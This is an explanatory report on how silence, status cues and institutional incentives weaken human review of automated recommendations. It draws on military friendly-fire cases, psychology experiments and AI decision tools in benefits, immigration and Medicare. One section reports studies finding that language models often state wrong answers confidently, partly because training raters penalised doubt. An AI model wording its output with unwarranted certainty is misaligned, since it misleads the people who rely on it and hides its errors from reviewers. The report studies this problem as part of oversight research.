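| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human |

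At level 5, the system acts only if the human approves, which human-factors researchers call management by consent. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time, which they call management by exception. Level 5 corresponds to what Baum and Laux call a gate, and level 6 to what they call a switch. Silence from a reviewer who is overloaded, asleep or cut off from the system therefore blocks every action at level 5 and permits every action at level 6. The record of a level 6 action may also look the same whether the reviewer studied the action or never saw it.

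The power to veto a system's action is no safeguard if the time to use it runs out before the reviewer can understand the case. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that any action a system completes before a human can intervene is in practice taken without authority. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) likewise say that passive monitoring is not enough once a system carries out tasks under supervision, and they call for fixed intervention points and enforced reviews. Both articles offer arguments rather than experiments, but the US Army had already experienced harm from action by default.

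### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Talbert's example of automation bias involves Patriot, a rule-based air and missile defense system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a human to direct each step, and the Army came to trust it. Hawley warned against this trust in 1992, without success.

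During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but a British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, which suggests that someone made a choice.

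The second shootdown is a clearer case of action by default. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check again before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries would now fire automatically. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

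The standby step was supposed to restore human consent, but the director did not realize that he was giving it. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Department of Defense policy required "positive human control" of such weapons. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met even if control meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

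### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, asks why the pilots misidentified the helicopters and why the crew of a nearby AWACS radar plane did not intervene. No rule made silence count as consent in this case, and the electronics involved were not AI.

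The F-15s were supposed to be the first aircraft in the no-fly zone that day, but the helicopters had entered about an hour earlier under an exception that nobody had explained to the fighter pilots. The AWACS controllers knew the helicopters were in the area. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct what happened after the lead F-15 pilot picked up a slow, low-flying contact:

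1. He sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft in the zone were supposed to answer with a particular code. The helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, so he did not get the expected reply.
2. He reported the contact to the AWACS, which replied that it had nothing on radar there.
3. He tried a second type of query. The display indicated a friendly aircraft for about a second, then no valid reply for the next four or five.
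4. He reported the contact again. This time a controller confirmed a radar return, but did not mention that it might be friendly.
5. He flew past, took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two".
6. He told the AWACS that the F-15s were about to attack, made one last electronic check and fired. The wingman shot down the other helicopter.

The electronic check could confirm that an aircraft was friendly, but a missing reply could mean a hostile aircraft, a wrong code or a technical fault. The accident board's president blamed the helicopters' code for the failed check, but GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's investigative agency, called that conclusion erroneous. A later Air Force analysis found that some of the queries should have worked regardless of the code, but could not explain why they failed.

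The wingman later testified that "tally two" meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took it as confirmation that they were Iraqi. The lead pilot was a captain in charge of the flight, but his wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded his squadron. The captain could have heard the reply as his commander's agreement, while the commander may have left the decision to the captain as flight leader. But the wingman never told the captain that he had been unable to identify the helicopters.

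Friendly signals from the helicopters began to appear on the controllers' radar screens about three minutes before the visual pass, according to a timeline in The Virginian-Pilot, but no one told the pilots. Identifying unknown aircraft was part of the AWACS crew's job, and the pilots had repeatedly heard that no friendly helicopters were there, so they had reason to treat the controllers' silence as confirmation.

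The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS, had the authority to stop the attack. GAO found that the pilots were supposed to report unidentified aircraft to him and did not. According to Leveson and colleagues, he was expecting them to ask for guidance, and he gave no order. About a week earlier, the officer in that role had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an intercept. They at first ignored the order, and the operations director reminded the fighter pilots of their duty to report.

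Snook attributes the crew's inaction partly to diffuse responsibility. Several people could have spoken, so each could assume that someone else would. He uses the term "fallacy of social redundancy" for the belief that more people automatically make an operation safer. Two experienced staff members were aboard to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area, where he read and napped. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the helicopters' symbol, which was no longer attached to its radar track. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

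Snook's broader theory is practical drift, in which what people do gradually departs from what the written procedures require. Controllers had stopped handing helicopters over to the colleague responsible for the no-fly zone, because helicopters usually stayed near its edge. Someone who knew only the written procedure would have expected that colleague to be tracking the helicopters. Leveson and colleagues dispute one of Snook's explanations, that a broken computer terminal had separated the two controllers. They point out that the handover did not normally happen even when the two sat side by side.

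### What a subordinate can infer from silence

The F-15 pilots could not see who on the AWACS was paying attention. A subordinate who gets no reply from a superior has the same problem. Suppose 10 percent of a tool's recommendations are bad, and a superior objects to 90 percent of the bad ones she reads and to none of the good ones. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *r* the share she reads and *o* the share of bad ones she objects to after reading them. Then:

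chance that a recommendation is bad, given silence = *p*(1 − *ro*) / [*p*(1 − *ro*) + (1 − *p*)]

If she reads everything, this is 0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90), or about 1 percent. If she reads one report in five, *ro* is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the result is 0.10 × 0.82 / (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90), or about 8 percent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the numbers are:

| | Reads all | Reads one in five | Reads none |
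|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Objections | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| Recommendations met with silence | 910 | 982 | 1,000 |
| Bad ones among them | 10 | 82 | 100 |
| Chance that an unopposed one is bad | 1.1% | 8.4% | 10% |

A subordinate who wrongly assumes that she reads everything will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly eight.

The error is more serious when the subordinate already thinks the recommendation is as likely to be bad as good. The superior's silence should lower the subordinate's estimate that it is bad from 50 percent to about 9 percent if the superior reads every report, but only to 45 percent if the superior reads one in five.

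Copying in more people helps less than it appears to. If three superiors each independently read one report in five, silence from all three still leaves a 5.8 percent chance that the recommendation is bad. One superior who reads every report is a much better safeguard. The three may also read less if they know others have received the report, as Snook's account of the AWACS crew suggests.

All these figures assume that she chooses which reports to read without regard to their quality. If she reads the ones that look most doubtful, her silence on the rest is more reassuring. But if she picks them by the tool's confidence score, she will miss errors in the reports that the tool scored highly.

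### Silence from below

Superiors also draw conclusions from what their subordinates do not say. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) introduced the term organizational silence for what happens when most employees withhold what they know about problems. They trace it partly to managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralize decisions and create few channels for criticism. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is futile or dangerous. In interviews that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published in 2003, 85 percent of 40 employees said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

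People may stay silent even under a boss who would welcome the objection. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) studied what they call implicit voice theories, beliefs about when it is safe to speak that people take for granted and seldom test. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a procedure or product personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
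- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will harm one's career.

The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is especially relevant to advisory tools, although Detert and Edmondson did not study them. A reviewer who thinks she must prove a doubt before raising it will stay silent until she has done the work that the tool was supposed to save her.

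Silence among colleagues can have the same effect even when no superior is involved. In pluralistic ignorance, each member of a group privately has doubts but takes the others' silence as a sign that they have none. Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it within six minutes. Only 10 percent reported it when they were with two people who worked for the researchers and ignored the smoke. In groups of three real participants, someone reported it in 38 percent of groups. If each participant had been as likely to act as a person alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups.

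Pluralistic ignorance also occurs among high-ranking people. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of American companies and found that the directors underestimated how much their colleagues shared their concerns about the company's strategy. This made them less likely to voice those concerns when the company was doing badly. None of these studies involved an AI tool.

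### When both sides are silent about the same output

Suppose a benefits agency's tool recommends stopping a family's payments. The caseworker suspects the tool has confused two people with similar names but cannot prove it. She forwards the recommendation to her supervisor with a standard note saying payments will stop on Friday unless he objects. The supervisor has forty such notes. He sees that the caseworker has raised no concern, assumes she checked the file and moves on. By Friday the caseworker has heard nothing and concludes that he found no problem. The payments stop, and the file shows that two people reviewed the decision.

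Neither the caseworker nor the supervisor endorsed the tool's recommendation. She took his silence as a judgment on the tool's output, but he thought he didn't need to judge it because she hadn't objected. To a third person reading the file later, the absence of objections would look like agreement between two reviewers.

Far more errors can get through than the institution expects. Suppose the caseworker notices 60 percent of bad recommendations and mentions 30 percent of those she notices, so she stops 18 percent. The supervisor reads one in five recommendations and objects to 90 percent of the bad ones he reads, so he also stops 18 percent. If their chances of catching an error are independent, 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67 percent, of the bad recommendations pass both. An institution that believed each would catch 90 percent would expect 1 percent to pass.

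Oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to be careless. A supervisor who hears few concerns has a reason to read fewer reports. The caseworker then hears fewer objections from him and may conclude that the tool has improved. Each could correct the other's mistake by saying how much they had checked, but nobody asks them to when the institution records only objections.

This account of how the two silences combine is an inference from research that did not involve AI tools. An AI tool may worsen the problem in two ways. It can produce recommendations faster than a supervisor can read them, which lowers *r*. It also provides an answer before anyone has spoken, so the group appears to have a view even when nobody in it has formed one.

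### When a silence rule is safe

Silence rules help when a superior has too many decisions to review. If a supervisor receives 100 recommendations a day and needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all would take more than eight hours. Requiring her explicit approval would create a backlog or lead her to approve cases without reading them. A silence rule lets subordinates get on with routine work and leaves her time for difficult cases. Hawley notes that operators who tried to control every engagement in a mass missile attack would be overwhelmed. For states, a silence rule also avoids a public vote on texts that they can accept but do not want to endorse.

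Whether to act on silence depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *q* be the chance that an unopposed recommendation is bad, *H* the harm from acting on a bad one and *D* the cost of holding up a good one. If holding up a bad recommendation costs nothing, acting by default is better on average when:

*qH* < (1 − *q*)*D*

In the earlier example, if the superior reads everything, acting by default is justified as long as the harm is less than 90 times the loss from delay. If she reads one report in five, the limit falls to about 11 times. A rule that was safe when a manager received ten reports a day can therefore become unsafe when an AI tool sends her a hundred, even if the tool is as accurate as the people it replaced.

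The UN procedure meets several conditions that informal silence does not. The president sends every state the text, so they all know a decision is pending. They also know when the period ends and how to object, and an objection from any one state stops adoption. They have at least three days to read a draft, and no action is taken in the meantime. The F-15 pilots, by contrast, fired before the AWACS controllers or the officers on the ground could issue instructions, even though the two slow helicopters posed no threat to them.

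A veto window for an AI tool would need similar protections, along with a record of which cases the reviewer opened. If the connection fails or the reviewer is absent, the clock should stop, because silence is then no evidence of what the reviewer thinks of the recommendation. Where the system acts first and reports afterward, as at level 7 of the automation scale, the institution must also be able to undo the action, which rules out firing a missile but may allow stopping a benefit payment for a day.

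Oktenli proposes reversing the default for irreversible actions, so that the system pauses for a limited time and aborts if no authorization arrives. It could still act alone on low-stakes tasks such as collecting more sensor data. This prevents an unread recommendation from going ahead, but it does not help when waiting is dangerous. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force required its specific authorization for every Patriot launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and Hawley observes that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

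## Do posture, tone and speaking order change what a group decides?

A subordinate who meets a superior in person can notice whether the superior sits upright, speaks firmly or gives an opinion first, as well as whether the superior approves or stays silent. In experiments, a confident manner in others made students more likely to give up a correct judgment. None of the posture experiments used an AI tool, but researchers have separately tested how confident wording affects people's trust in language models.

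### Judging competence from status cues

People who work on a problem together seldom know how good each of them is at it. According to expectation states theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues began to develop in the 1950s, each member forms expectations about how useful everyone's contributions will be, including their own. Members who seem capable get more chances to speak, receive more favorable reactions and have more influence when people disagree. The others contribute less, so the group sees little that could correct its initial expectations.

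These expectations often come from stereotypes. Correll and Ridgeway explain in *Expectation States Theory* how cultural beliefs about social categories make it harder for women in work groups to become leaders or be accepted as leaders. Status cues such as a steady voice or a straight back can create expectations in the same way, because people treat them as signs of ability.

Researchers distinguish cues of ability from cues of threat. Direct eye contact and an upright posture suggest that someone knows the subject, while staring or looming over a colleague suggests a wish to control them. Driskell and Salas, in *The effect of content and demeanor on reactions to dominance behavior*, say that trying to control people through threat is generally ineffective and makes them think worse of whoever tries it. The difference matters for oversight because a reviewer who is impressed by a colleague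 may stop believing that a recommendation is wrong, whereas one who feels threatened may still believe it and tell someone else later.

Most of these cues say less about rank than people think. Hall, Coats and Smith LeBeau, in *Nonverbal Behavior and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations*, pooled earlier research and found that beliefs about how powerful people behave were stronger than the actual differences in behavior. They set aside one measure because the evidence for it was already clear:

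visual dominance ratio = share of speaking time spent looking at the other person / share of listening time spent looking at them

Someone who looks at a colleague for 60 percent of the time they spend speaking and 40 percent of the time they spend listening has a visual dominance ratio of 1.5. People with higher rank or more expertise tend to have higher ratios, and observers judge people with higher ratios to be more powerful. But anyone can raise their ratio by looking away more while others talk.

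### A confident supervisor with the wrong answer

Locke and Anderson (2015), in *The downside of looking like a leader*, tested how a supervisor's manner affects a subordinate. In three studies, students worked in pairs. The supervisor evaluated the subordinate and would decide how to split any cash prize the pair won.

In the first study, 43 pairs of students, each with a supervisor and a subordinate, discussed how to solve problems at a video store. The researchers assigned the roles at random but told the students the roles were based on work history. They then scored each person's confidence from video, using eye contact, posture, loudness and an overall rating. The more confident the supervisor seemed, the smaller the subordinate's share of speaking time. The subordinate's confidence had no significant effect on the supervisor.

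This result is hard to interpret, since one person's share of the conversation automatically falls when the other talks more. The supervisors also knew more about the problem because they had read memos about the store while their subordinates did a clerical task.

The second study was a better test. A male research assistant played the supervisor for all 69 students in the analysis, using the same prepared arguments each time. He sat up straight, made frequent eye contact and spoke fluently with some students, but slumped, fidgeted and hesitated with others.

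Each pair had to choose one of three job candidates. The student had confidential information that made one candidate clearly the weakest, including that the candidate was often late to meetings. In a pretest, only one of 21 people who saw all the information chose this candidate. The supervisor always opened the discussion by naming this candidate as his choice and never changed his mind, but he made it clear that the pair could report that they were undecided.

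The students privately wrote down their own choice before the discussion, and the researchers excluded those who had already picked the weakest candidate, who was also the supervisor's choice. Everyone who accepted that choice had given up a better answer. The confident supervisor's choice was accepted by 69 percent of students, and the unconfident supervisor's by 42 percent. The sample was small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 50 percentage points.

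For the third study, Locke and Anderson hired a professional actor, recruited students in the United Kingdom and included 75 of them in the analysis. The actor varied both how confident and how open he seemed. In the open version he faced the student, nodded while listening and began by asking what the student thought. In the closed version he sat at an angle and began by asking whether he should go ahead and put down his own preference.

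| Supervisor's manner | Students who accepted the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| Study 2: confident | 69% |
| Study 2: unconfident | 42% |
| Study 3: confident and open | 94% |
| Study 3: confident and closed | 90% |
| Study 3: unconfident and open | 70% |
| Study 3: unconfident and closed | 65% |

Overall, 92 percent of students in the third study accepted a confident supervisor's choice, and 68 percent accepted an unconfident one's. Students participated more in the discussion when the confident supervisor was open, but they did not resist his choice more often. Based on the percentages, only 3 of the 38 students who faced a confident supervisor refused, so the study was unlikely to detect a modest benefit from openness. Still, a manager who invites and receives many comments can't conclude that people would have stopped a bad decision.

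If the students are treated as reviewers, their catch rate in the second study was 31 percent with the confident supervisor and 58 percent with the unconfident one. Many gave way even though they had the decisive information and had already written down an independent judgment. Writing down an answer first does not protect it if the reviewer must then reach agreement with a superior.

Even the unconfident supervisors often got their way, and did so much more often in the third study than in the second. The students in the two studies came from different countries, and the actor's unconfident performance was also less extreme than the assistant's (coders rated them 3.05 and 2.00 out of 7 for confidence). Neither study had a condition in which the student spoke first or the partner had no authority, so the results do not show how much of the remaining deference came from rank.

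Students in the second study rated the confident supervisor as both more competent and more threatening. Perceived competence helped explain why they participated less, but the 95 percent confidence interval for this effect (−0.53 to −0.02) barely excluded zero. The effect through perceived threat was not significant, but its interval (−0.26 to 0.04) barely included zero, so the contrast between the two is not sharp. The researchers tested these explanations only for participation, not for accepting the wrong choice.

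All the participants were students who worked briefly with strangers. A nurse who has worked with a physician for years has better evidence of the physician's ability than posture, so posture may matter less. The nurse also has more to lose by disagreeing than the students did.

### Dominant postures and power poses

People also adjust their posture in response to someone else's. In *Power moves* (Tiedens and Fragale, 2003), participants interacted with a person who was secretly working for the researchers. According to In-Mind's *The Naked Power*, this person sat opposite them, either with arms and legs outstretched or in a constricted pose. On average, participants took up less space when the person spread out and more when the person did not. They also liked the person more and felt more comfortable when the two postures were opposites.

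Two people can settle into dominant and submissive postures because both find the arrangement comfortable. But Tiedens and Fragale did not test whether people who drew in their limbs also became less willing to object.

Other responses to dominance are less clearly submissive. In *Nonverbal Reactions to Conversational Interruption*, Farley and colleagues (2010) paired 150 participants with assistants who interrupted some of them. The interrupted participants nodded more than the others, but they also interrupted back. A superior who takes a subordinate's nods for agreement may be misreading them. Dominant people may also get less scrutiny. In two eye-tracking experiments reported in *Visual Attention to Powerful Postures*, viewers of photographs looked less at the faces and upper bodies of people in dominant poses.

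These studies are about how posture affects other people. A more famous claim is that a "power pose" changes the person who adopts it. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that expansive poses raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with a larger sample. Their participants felt more powerful but did not take more risks or show hormonal changes, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Fortune reported in 2016 that Carney no longer believed the effects were real.

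A 2022 meta-analysis by Körner and colleagues covered 88 studies with 9,779 participants. According to FORRT's *Power Posing*, body position affected how powerful people said they felt but had no reliable effect on their physiology. The evidence on behavior was mixed. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *If you stand like Wonder Woman or Superman, will you feel stronger?* that many studies had found behavioral effects, but these were less reliable and more subject to publication bias, the tendency for journals to print positive results.

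Cuddy defends the field by pointing to this meta-analysis and several other reviews, most by researchers unconnected to her. The evidence supports an effect on feelings. A reviewer who stands tall before a meeting may feel more powerful, but there is little reason to expect more or better overrides of AI advice.

### Who speaks first

Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) had small groups of students solve math problems together. In 94 percent of cases, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that group members also thought those who spoke most were the smartest, even though these people gave more wrong answers than quieter members. On average, the leaders' scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, were no higher than anyone else's. Anderson's explanation was that dominant people "jumped in first and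 nobody questioned what they said".

Like any agreement rate, the 94 percent does not show how many of the wrong first answers survived.

A superior who comments first on a recommendation has the advantages of both rank and speaking first. But speaking order can matter even when nobody is afraid or overly impressed. Suppose a panel has to answer a yes-or-no question. Its senior member is right 80 percent of the time and each of its four junior members 70 percent, with unrelated errors. If the senior speaks first, a junior who disagrees should still go along, because the odds favor the senior by (0.8/0.2) / (0.7/0.3), or about 1.7 to 1. The next junior learns nothing from that agreement, since the first junior would have agreed in any case, so everyone ends up repeating the senior's answer.

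Economists call this an information cascade. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) produced cascades in a laboratory with participants of equal rank, who each saw a private clue and then took turns announcing a guess.

In the example, the order of speaking changes how often the panel is right:

| How the panel decides | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Senior speaks first | 80% |
| Juniors speak first | 84% |
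| All vote at once, by majority | 86% |

Hearing the juniors first recovers only part of the lost information, because once the first two juniors agree, everyone after them should follow. Having everyone vote at the same time avoids this problem.

When a panel sees an AI tool's recommendation before the discussion, the recommendation acts as the first answer given. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, each member should accept its recommendation whatever they think, so the panel catches none of its errors. Suppose instead that the members write down their answers before they see the recommendation, and override it only if the senior and at least three juniors disagree with it. They then catch 52 percent of the tool's errors and wrongly override 1.7 percent of its correct recommendations. The final error rate falls from 10 to about 6 percent.

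The calculation assumes that members are equally sure of every answer. But a reviewer may have decisive evidence in a particular case and should raise it whatever the speaking order. Reviewers who read the same file also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from separate votes.

### Rules that protect junior members

Some courts have long had rules to keep senior members from determining the group's decision. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, describes the speaking order in a Sanhedrin, or rabbinic court. The most senior judge spoke first in property cases, but the junior judges, who sat at the side, spoke first in capital cases. The Talmud, a later commentary, links this order to a biblical verse, read as a ban on contradicting a superior. Under that ban, a junior who favored acquittal would have had to keep quiet if the senior judge had already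 argued for conviction, so speaking first let juniors give their opinion without needing the courage to disagree.

The Talmud also records an opinion that a defendant must go free if every judge votes to convict, because no judge would then keep looking for grounds to acquit.

In early American courts-martial, which tried members of the armed forces, junior members also voted first. The Articles of War required voting to "begin with the youngest in commission." Today the Uniform Code of Military Justice requires a secret written ballot, and the junior member counts the votes. Court-martial rules forbid members to use superior rank to control how others judge the case.

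A secret ballot lets a junior officer vote against a colonel without the colonel knowing, but the colonel may already have swayed the discussion. If juniors speak first, they give their opening views before hearing the colonel's, but everyone knows who disagreed. With a secret ballot, if a junior keeps quiet and only votes no, the others never learn what the junior knew. In Locke and Anderson's task, for example, only the student knew the candidate's main weaknesses.

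Not every court tries to limit the influence of senior members. At the US Supreme Court's private conferences, the chief justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority. The long history of junior-first rules does not prove that they improve verdicts. If every member of a panel has read an AI tool's recommendation beforehand, neither junior-first rules nor a secret ballot would remove the tool's influence, although a secret ballot does protect members from their superior's.

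### Confident wording by language models

A language model's wording can sound certain or hesitant. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less and were more accurate in their own. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

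Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

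Zhengtao Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three levels of uncertainty expressed by a model with 156 people playing Codenames, a word-guessing game. People did best and trusted the model most when it expressed a medium level. If a model hedges every recommendation or none, a reviewer has no way to tell which ones need checking.

Training can push models toward sounding certain. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when they were wrong. When the models were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47 percent of their confident answers were wrong. The researchers traced part of the problem to the human ratings used in training, because raters tended to mark down text that expressed doubt. Current models make far fewer errors, so the 47 percent figure is out of date, but a preference for confident text could still affect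 how they word their remaining errors.

Confident wording and confident posture are imperfect evidence of good judgment, because either can change without the judgment getting better or worse. But a developer can set a model's wording for every user at once and test whether it matches the model's accuracy, while an institution has much less control over how its senior staff sit and speak.

No published experiment appears to vary a superior's posture or tone while the superior endorses an AI recommendation. A confident delivery could hide the AI's uncertainty, because superiors often pass on a tool's output in their own words. Suppose a model labels a face match as possible but uncertain, and a supervisor firmly tells the team that the system has found the suspect. A junior who never sees the original output will not know that the match was uncertain.

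## What does a reviewer risk by disagreeing with the tool?

A reviewer who still thinks a tool's recommendation is wrong after hearing from her superiors and colleagues has to decide whether to act on that opinion. Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, was sure the sepsis alert was wrong but drew the blood anyway, partly because she expected trouble if she refused. An institution can get this result without ordering anyone to agree with a tool, as long as overriding it is harder or riskier for the reviewer than approving.

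### Agreeing with a tool that is probably wrong

Let *p* be the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that the tool is wrong. Let *W* be what it costs her to be wrong with the tool, *A* what it costs her to be wrong against it, and *J* the effort of justifying an override, which she has to make whether or not she is right. Then:

expected cost of agreeing = *pW*

expected cost of overriding = (1 − *p*)*A* + *J*

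If she considers only her own costs, she should override when *p* is greater than (*A* + *J*) / (*A* + *W*).

Suppose a benefits caseworker thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a recommendation to stop a family's payments is wrong. If she approves it and it is wrong, her supervisor accepts that she followed the system, and she spends two hours putting the case right. If she overrides it and the tool was right, she spends ten hours answering questions in an inquiry. Any override also takes half an hour to justify. Agreeing therefore takes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 hours of her time on average and overriding takes 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 = 3.5 hours, so she agrees even though she thinks the tool is probably wrong.

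To override, she would have to be 87.5 percent sure. The institution could lower that figure in several ways:

| Change | How sure she must be to override |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| No written justification | 83% |
| Two hours' trouble for either mistake | 62.5% |
| Both changes | 50% |

In this example, she would decide differently if the agency treated the two mistakes equally, but not if it only dropped the paperwork. Paperwork matters more when the agency seldom discovers mistakes. If it discovers only one in ten, she loses an average of 12 minutes when she wrongly agrees with the tool, less than the half hour it takes to justify an override. She would then agree even if she were certain that the tool was wrong, as she would whenever *J* is greater than *W*.

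The calculation leaves out the decision's effect on the family. If the caseworker would give up more than about five and a quarter hours of her own time to avoid a wrong decision, she overrides at 70 percent despite the burden on her. Some reviewers care that much, as Adam Hart did when he refused to start the fluids in Nevada. But an institution that depends on such people leaves them worse off for correcting its tool.

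### Unequal paperwork

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases immigration officials should act on next. It applies rules the department wrote and does not learn from data. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests, reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving whatever the tool suggests.

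The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because an official still has to enter the action in a separate casework system. If so, accepting takes some work too, and the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting is smaller than the rule about reasons suggests.

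The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that IPIC only prioritises cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, but Privacy International says that training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. The ICO accepted the department's account in a ruling on whether the department could withhold documents. That ruling did not assess how well officials review the tool's output. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO in August 2025, argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

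According to a statement on behalf of affected migrants, published by Privacy International, officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. This would be expected if the software asks for reasons only after a rejection, and it does not show that those officials failed to think. Measuring the effect of the unequal paperwork would require comparing rejection rates with and without it. Asking for reasons after a rejection can also be justified, because the people who maintain the rules need to know where the rules fail.

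Reviewers can be expected to justify disagreeing with the tool even when no form requires it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI or other decision software in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director told them that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." He said his team usually went with the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to object, and anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team.

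The six doctors in the study also used tools that made recommendations, but they described evaluating and overriding those recommendations as a normal part of the job. This difference partly reflects how Lee and colleagues sorted the cases, because they classed a recommendation tool as a "manager" when the workplace expected people to follow it and to justify departures. The study has too few interviews to show how common either arrangement is, but it suggests that what a reviewer risks by overriding a tool depends on the workplace as well as the software.

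It is sometimes reasonable for reviewers to face a high personal risk when they override a tool. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the scheduling system disrupted everyone else's work. When many people's tasks depend on one plan, an override that one person makes alone can do harm even if it improves their part of the plan. This argument is much weaker for a hiring recommendation, because rejecting the tool's candidate does not disrupt anyone else's schedule.

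### Targets and monitoring

A performance target can make disagreement risky even when nobody examines individual overrides. The best-known allegation concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed rehabilitation care for older Americans with private Medicare plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home or other facility. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, tightened from an earlier target of 3 percent. Former employees said staff who missed the 1 percent target risked discipline or dismissal.

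One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so any employee who allowed one more day would exceed the target for that patient. Even if the target applied to an average over 50 such patients, it would allow only ten extra days in total. An employee who thought three patients each needed four more days would have to find others who could leave early. A target like this is set before anyone knows how often the tool will be wrong, yet it limits how often a reviewer can disagree.

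UnitedHealth said nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but is a guide that helps families and care providers plan. It said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This reply leaves open whether managers judged employees by how closely they kept to the predictions.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. They presented this as the tool's error rate. As with Cigna's denials, appeals are a poor guide to that rate, since patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two go forward, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the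 allegations about targets were true.

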